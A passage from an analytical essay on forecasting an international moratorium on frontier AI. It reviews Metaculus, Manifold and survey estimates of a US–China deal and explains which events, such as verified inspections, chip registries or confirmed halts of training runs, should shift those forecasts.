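On one Metaculus page, 12 forecasters predicted when AI would be capable of developing AI software, with and without a US restriction on compute before 2026. They apparently expected July 2028 with the restriction and April 2027 without it, a delay of 15 months. The United States imposed no such restriction, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast and nobody can check it. Twelve forecasters are also too few to rely on. And if they thought the government would restrict compute only when the capability was close, the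 15 months would understate how much a restriction delays that capability.

### How likely forecasters think a deal is

In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. This forecast, which 144 people contributed to, is probably the most relevant estimate for a moratorium.

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* was priced at 23% in March 2026, higher than Metaculus's 9%, but it covers a longer period, to the end of 2033. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, and few people had traded on this question. If the yearly chance implied by Metaculus's 9% stayed the same, the cumulative chance would reach about 24% by the end of 2033, close to Manifold's price. The same yearly chance gives about 15% by the end of 2030, the figure in the worked example.

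Under Manifold's terms, an agreement must halt or prohibit frontier systems beyond a threshold, or impose limits strict enough to prevent AGI. It must be binding or enforced, for example through inspections, chip controls or penalties. Its members must include the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom. A smaller coalition would also qualify if it committed to sanctions or export controls against non-members and credibly threatened stronger action. A promise by the United States and China to restrain only themselves would therefore not count, although it might delay AGI more than any other agreement. MIRI's draft probably would count, because it provides for action against countries that continue development.

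Other forecasts concern weaker agreements. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development, so a treaty that only required countries to share information might qualify. In July 2025, users gave it a 19% chance by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. A month later, the figures for 2030 and 2035 had fallen to 16% and 25%. Estimates had been much higher in January 2025 on a nearly identical question, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, at 35%, 59% and 71% for the same three years. That question required the two countries only to sign a treaty, and countries sometimes sign treaties they never ratify, but this can hardly explain such a large gap. Only about 20 people had answered each question, so much of the difference may reflect who happened to take part.

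In July 2026, Metaculus users gave a 35% chance that there would be a new international organisation focused on AI safety before 2029. To count, the organisation must include at least three members of the G7 group of rich democracies, but it doesn't have to include China or have the power to limit AI development. Users listed American opposition as the main obstacle and said an AI disaster could force cooperation.

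Governments might also act alone. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 39.9% chance that the United States would restrict compute capacity before 2050. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American export controls on Anthropic's models, which came soon after the survey closed, did not count as such a restriction because the company had already released the models.

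A ban on release would push back the date in the institute's own AGI forecast, which requires a commercially available system. The capability itself might still arrive on time, because the ban would not stop a company from training AGI and using it internally.

| Event | Probability | Date of estimate | Would it delay AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American–Chinese agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | 9% | June 2026 | Yes, if the limits are low enough |
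| Enforced international moratorium by the end of 2033 | 23% | March 2026 | Yes, if it comes before AGI |
| United States and China in a treaty that controls or monitors AI by 2035 | 25% | August 2025 | Not if it only monitors |
| New AI safety organisation with three G7 members before 2029 | 35% | July 2026 | Not by itself |
| Western government restricts a model's first release by 2030 | 50% | May–June 2026 | Mainly its commercial release |

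Forecasts about company pauses are a poor substitute for forecasts of a treaty. In June 2025, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) stood at 2.5% for a halt to all training runs above a certain size before 2026. Under the resolution terms, as copied in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a pause of any length counted, so a company could have satisfied them by stopping for a week. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reports a much higher price from October 2026 on a real-money market, but gives no resolution terms. The price suggests that traders no longer found a company pause far-fetched, but it is weak evidence about the chance of a halt that binds every developer for years.

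Foreign policy experts also doubt that governments will agree on common rules for AI. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a Council on Foreign Relations survey that drew 362 responses between April and June 2026. Respondents predicted how coherent AI governance would be in 2035 on a scale up to 100, where the lowest score meant that every major country followed its own framework and the highest meant common rules with enforcement. More than 80% gave a score below 50, and the median was 29. Yet respondents thought an agreement between Washington and Beijing was the most likely starting point for a binding multilateral one. Most of them lived in North America, and only 39% said they were familiar with technical developments in AI, so the survey is better evidence about diplomacy than about AGI.

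More than 70% of those surveyed thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050. If such an event happens, they see a 25% chance that it comes by 2031, so the overall chance by 2031 is about 16%. If half of such events led to a moratorium, this would contribute about eight percentage points to the chance of a moratorium by 2031. Half is probably too high, because an accident that kills 50 people is far smaller than the disaster the Harris brothers have in mind.

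All these estimates of an agreement predate the September 2026 summit, which is not a strong reason to raise them. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the White House gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not say what information the two sides would share. The channel would not satisfy Metaculus's question about limits or Manifold's about a moratorium.

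### Events that should change a forecast

An event should raise the estimated chance of a deal only if it is more likely when governments are heading for one. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10%, and joint statements of concern would appear within a year in 90% of cases where governments are heading for a deal and 70% of cases where they are not. A statement should then raise the estimate only to 12.5%. If a trial inspection would take place within a year in 60% of cases where a deal is coming and 5% of the others, an inspection should raise the estimate from the same 10% to 57%, and a year without one should lower it to about 4.5%. These percentages are guesses, but they show why forecasters should give much more weight to demanding and unusual steps than to declarations.

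A trial inspection would be most informative if the operator tried hard to defeat it. For example, American and Chinese inspectors could visit a working data centre where a skilled team had hidden a training run among ordinary computations. If the inspectors found it, forecasters should raise their estimates of the chance of a deal and the chance that it would hold. If the team kept escaping detection, forecasters should give less weight to agreements that let people keep using AI chips. A demonstration with a cooperative operator would show that governments were willing to work together, but would reveal little about whether they could detect cheating.

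A shared chip registry would also be a strong sign, provided each government could check the other's entries. Chips are valuable and their locations can be sensitive, so governments would be unlikely to exchange this information just for show. If the entries matched factory records and intelligence estimates, a large covert project would be less plausible. If hundreds of thousands of chips were missing from the registry, forecasters should consider a deal less likely to last, even if governments had become more likely to sign one.

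The strongest evidence would be one country stopping a large training run and its rival confirming that it had stopped. This would show that a government could make a company give up something valuable, and that the rival trusted the checks. The rival would need to repeat them over several months, because the developer could restart the run or move it elsewhere. A company's announcement that it had stopped a run would be much weaker evidence, because the company might have stopped for technical or commercial reasons.

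Smaller steps could come before a moratorium. One question on Manifold (2026) is whether the United States and China will commit to a shared technical benchmark for AI safety by the end of 2027. Such a benchmark would not by itself limit AI development. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* distinguishes risk-reduction talks from arms-control negotiations over such limits. Progress in risk-reduction talks should raise the estimated chance of a moratorium only slightly unless limits are on the agenda.

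After a deal takes effect, forecasters should watch how governments respond to suspected breaches. A prompt investigation followed by a penalty would suggest that the deal might last. Repeated delays for inspectors would suggest that it might not, even if nobody had proved a violation. Steps that are hard to reverse, such as converting chip factories or destroying old chips, would be better evidence that the deal will last than a promise to renew it.

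An event that changes the chance of a moratorium can also change the technical forecast. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as evidence that AI had already become dangerous enough for governments to restrict it. If a government halted a training run because the model was unexpectedly capable, a moratorium would become more likely, but AGI would also look closer. Suppose the chance of a deal doubled from 15% to 30%, with a 50% chance of the deal holding, while the chance of AGI by 2032 without a deal rose from 60% to 75%. Even if the figures for AGI under a deal stayed the same, the overall forecast would rise from 55.1% to 60.8%.
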